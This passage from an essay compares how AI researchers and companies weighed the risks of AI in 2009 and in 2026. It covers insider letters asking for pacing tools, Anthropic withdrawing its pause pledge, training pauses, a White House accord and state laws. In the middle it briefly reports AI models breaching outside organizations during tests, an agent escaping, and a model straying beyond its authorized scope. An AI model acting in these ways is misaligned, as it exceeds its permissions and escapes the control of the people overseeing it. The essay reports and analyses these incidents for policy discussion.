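Their request was limited. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes them asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They argued that no company or country could slow down alone. Such tools would presumably include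 ways for one country to check that another had slowed down.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which did not exist in 2009. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by defecting, whatever the others do. If every laboratory slowed down, all would have more time for safety, but one that slowed down alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals, and AI would be developed almost as fast as before.

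According to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026), none of the earlier appeals had made the slightest difference, though its writer hoped people might listen to engineers. It quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who feared an international race that no nation would win, and Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, who wrote that fewer than 10,000 people worked full-time on reducing the risks.

There are reasons for suspicion. In 2023, leaders of AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which asked for no specific restrictions, but almost none of them signed the letter that demanded a pause. The 2026 signers asked only for ways to slow down in future, which would not immediately burden their employers. The Next Web also noted that the same laboratories had championed openness days earlier in a letter defending open-weight models, though the programmer Simon Willison points out that Anthropic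 did not sign it. Anyone can download the parameters of such models, so a developer cannot take one back after releasing it, and international pacing would be harder to enforce.

Even so, more than a thousand people asked a government to make it possible to slow their own employers down. None of the 2009 panel's recommendations could have required a comparable sacrifice from its members. Nearly a quarter of the first signers withheld their names, which suggests that some thought signing carried a personal risk.

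In September, Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a paper on the intelligence explosion with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. The paper had more than 20 authors, according to *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (Exame, 2026). Some of its extrapolations, which the researchers called tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. The 2009 panel had asked researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and estimate its likelihood. Seventeen years later, researchers from universities and competing companies were working on the question together and had given a date that readers can check.

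### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise, made in 2023, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Gene-splicing companies in the 1970s never faced a test like this. Anthropic abandoned the norm even though it had written it itself and had talked about AI's dangers more than most of its rivals.

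Five months later, companies did pause. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to stop training, Axios reports. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had found that its own models had breached outside organizations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent escaped again in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized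 scope in internal tests.

These pauses are evidence that companies can stop even in a race. Blue and Hogan had rated the chance of a moratorium as "slim to none", and shelving a finished model must have cost OpenAI money. But the companies acted after something had gone wrong, stopped only part of their work, and decided for themselves when to resume. The biologists had stopped before any accident, and they did not resume until a conference of their peers had agreed on safeguards.

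Outside checks have also grown, though mostly by invitation. On 12 September, Amodei promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. METR's study of Anthropic must already have been under way, so at least some access did not depend on the promise.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These commitments are more concrete than the 2017 principles, since anyone with access can check whether a company has appointed an auditor. The signers could also commit their companies, which Horvitz and Dean could not do in 2009. But the accord, which Trump called "morally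 binding", is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Binding rules have come from legislators instead. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". The sponsors describe their laws as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. Legislators did not need the companies' agreement to pass them, although companies can lobby against such laws.

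### Company influence or better evidence?

We can't conclude that commercialization made people more worried, or at least readier to say so. Each later group also had far more evidence than the 2009 panel, and that alone could account for the greater concern. The 2017 participants had seen neural networks beat people at image recognition and the board game Go. The AAAI's 2025 panel had seen ChatGPT, and the signers of the July 2026 letter had just learned about the Hugging Face break-in.

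The second AAAI panel is the best way to separate the two explanations. It closely matched the 2009 panel in convener, size and share of company members, and seven people served on both. Yet its chapter on safety treats loss of control as a serious and unsolved problem. Company members cannot be the reason, because there were hardly any more of them than in 2009. The comparison is imperfect, though. Russell, who co-chaired that chapter, had warned about the subject for a decade, and by 2025 companies dominated the field in which every academic worked.

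People compared in the same year have the same public evidence. Fortune (2025) compared the AAAI survey with the forecasts of company leaders that March. Altman wrote that systems that start to point to general AI were "coming into view", and Amodei thought it could arrive as early as 2026, while most of the surveyed researchers doubted that current approaches would get there. Company leaders knew about unreleased models that the academics had not seen. They also needed investors, and Fortune noted that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. People who expect general AI soon are also more likely to start or join a company trying to build it. But LeCun, who worked for Meta, agreed with the academics, so employment alone did not determine people's views.

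One event does suggest that commerce influenced deliberation. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise, although evidence of danger had grown in the meantime. If evidence had been the only influence, the promise should have become firmer. Anthropic could answer, perhaps rightly, that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful companies. But that argument depends on having competitors, and a university laboratory in 2009 had no reason to make it.
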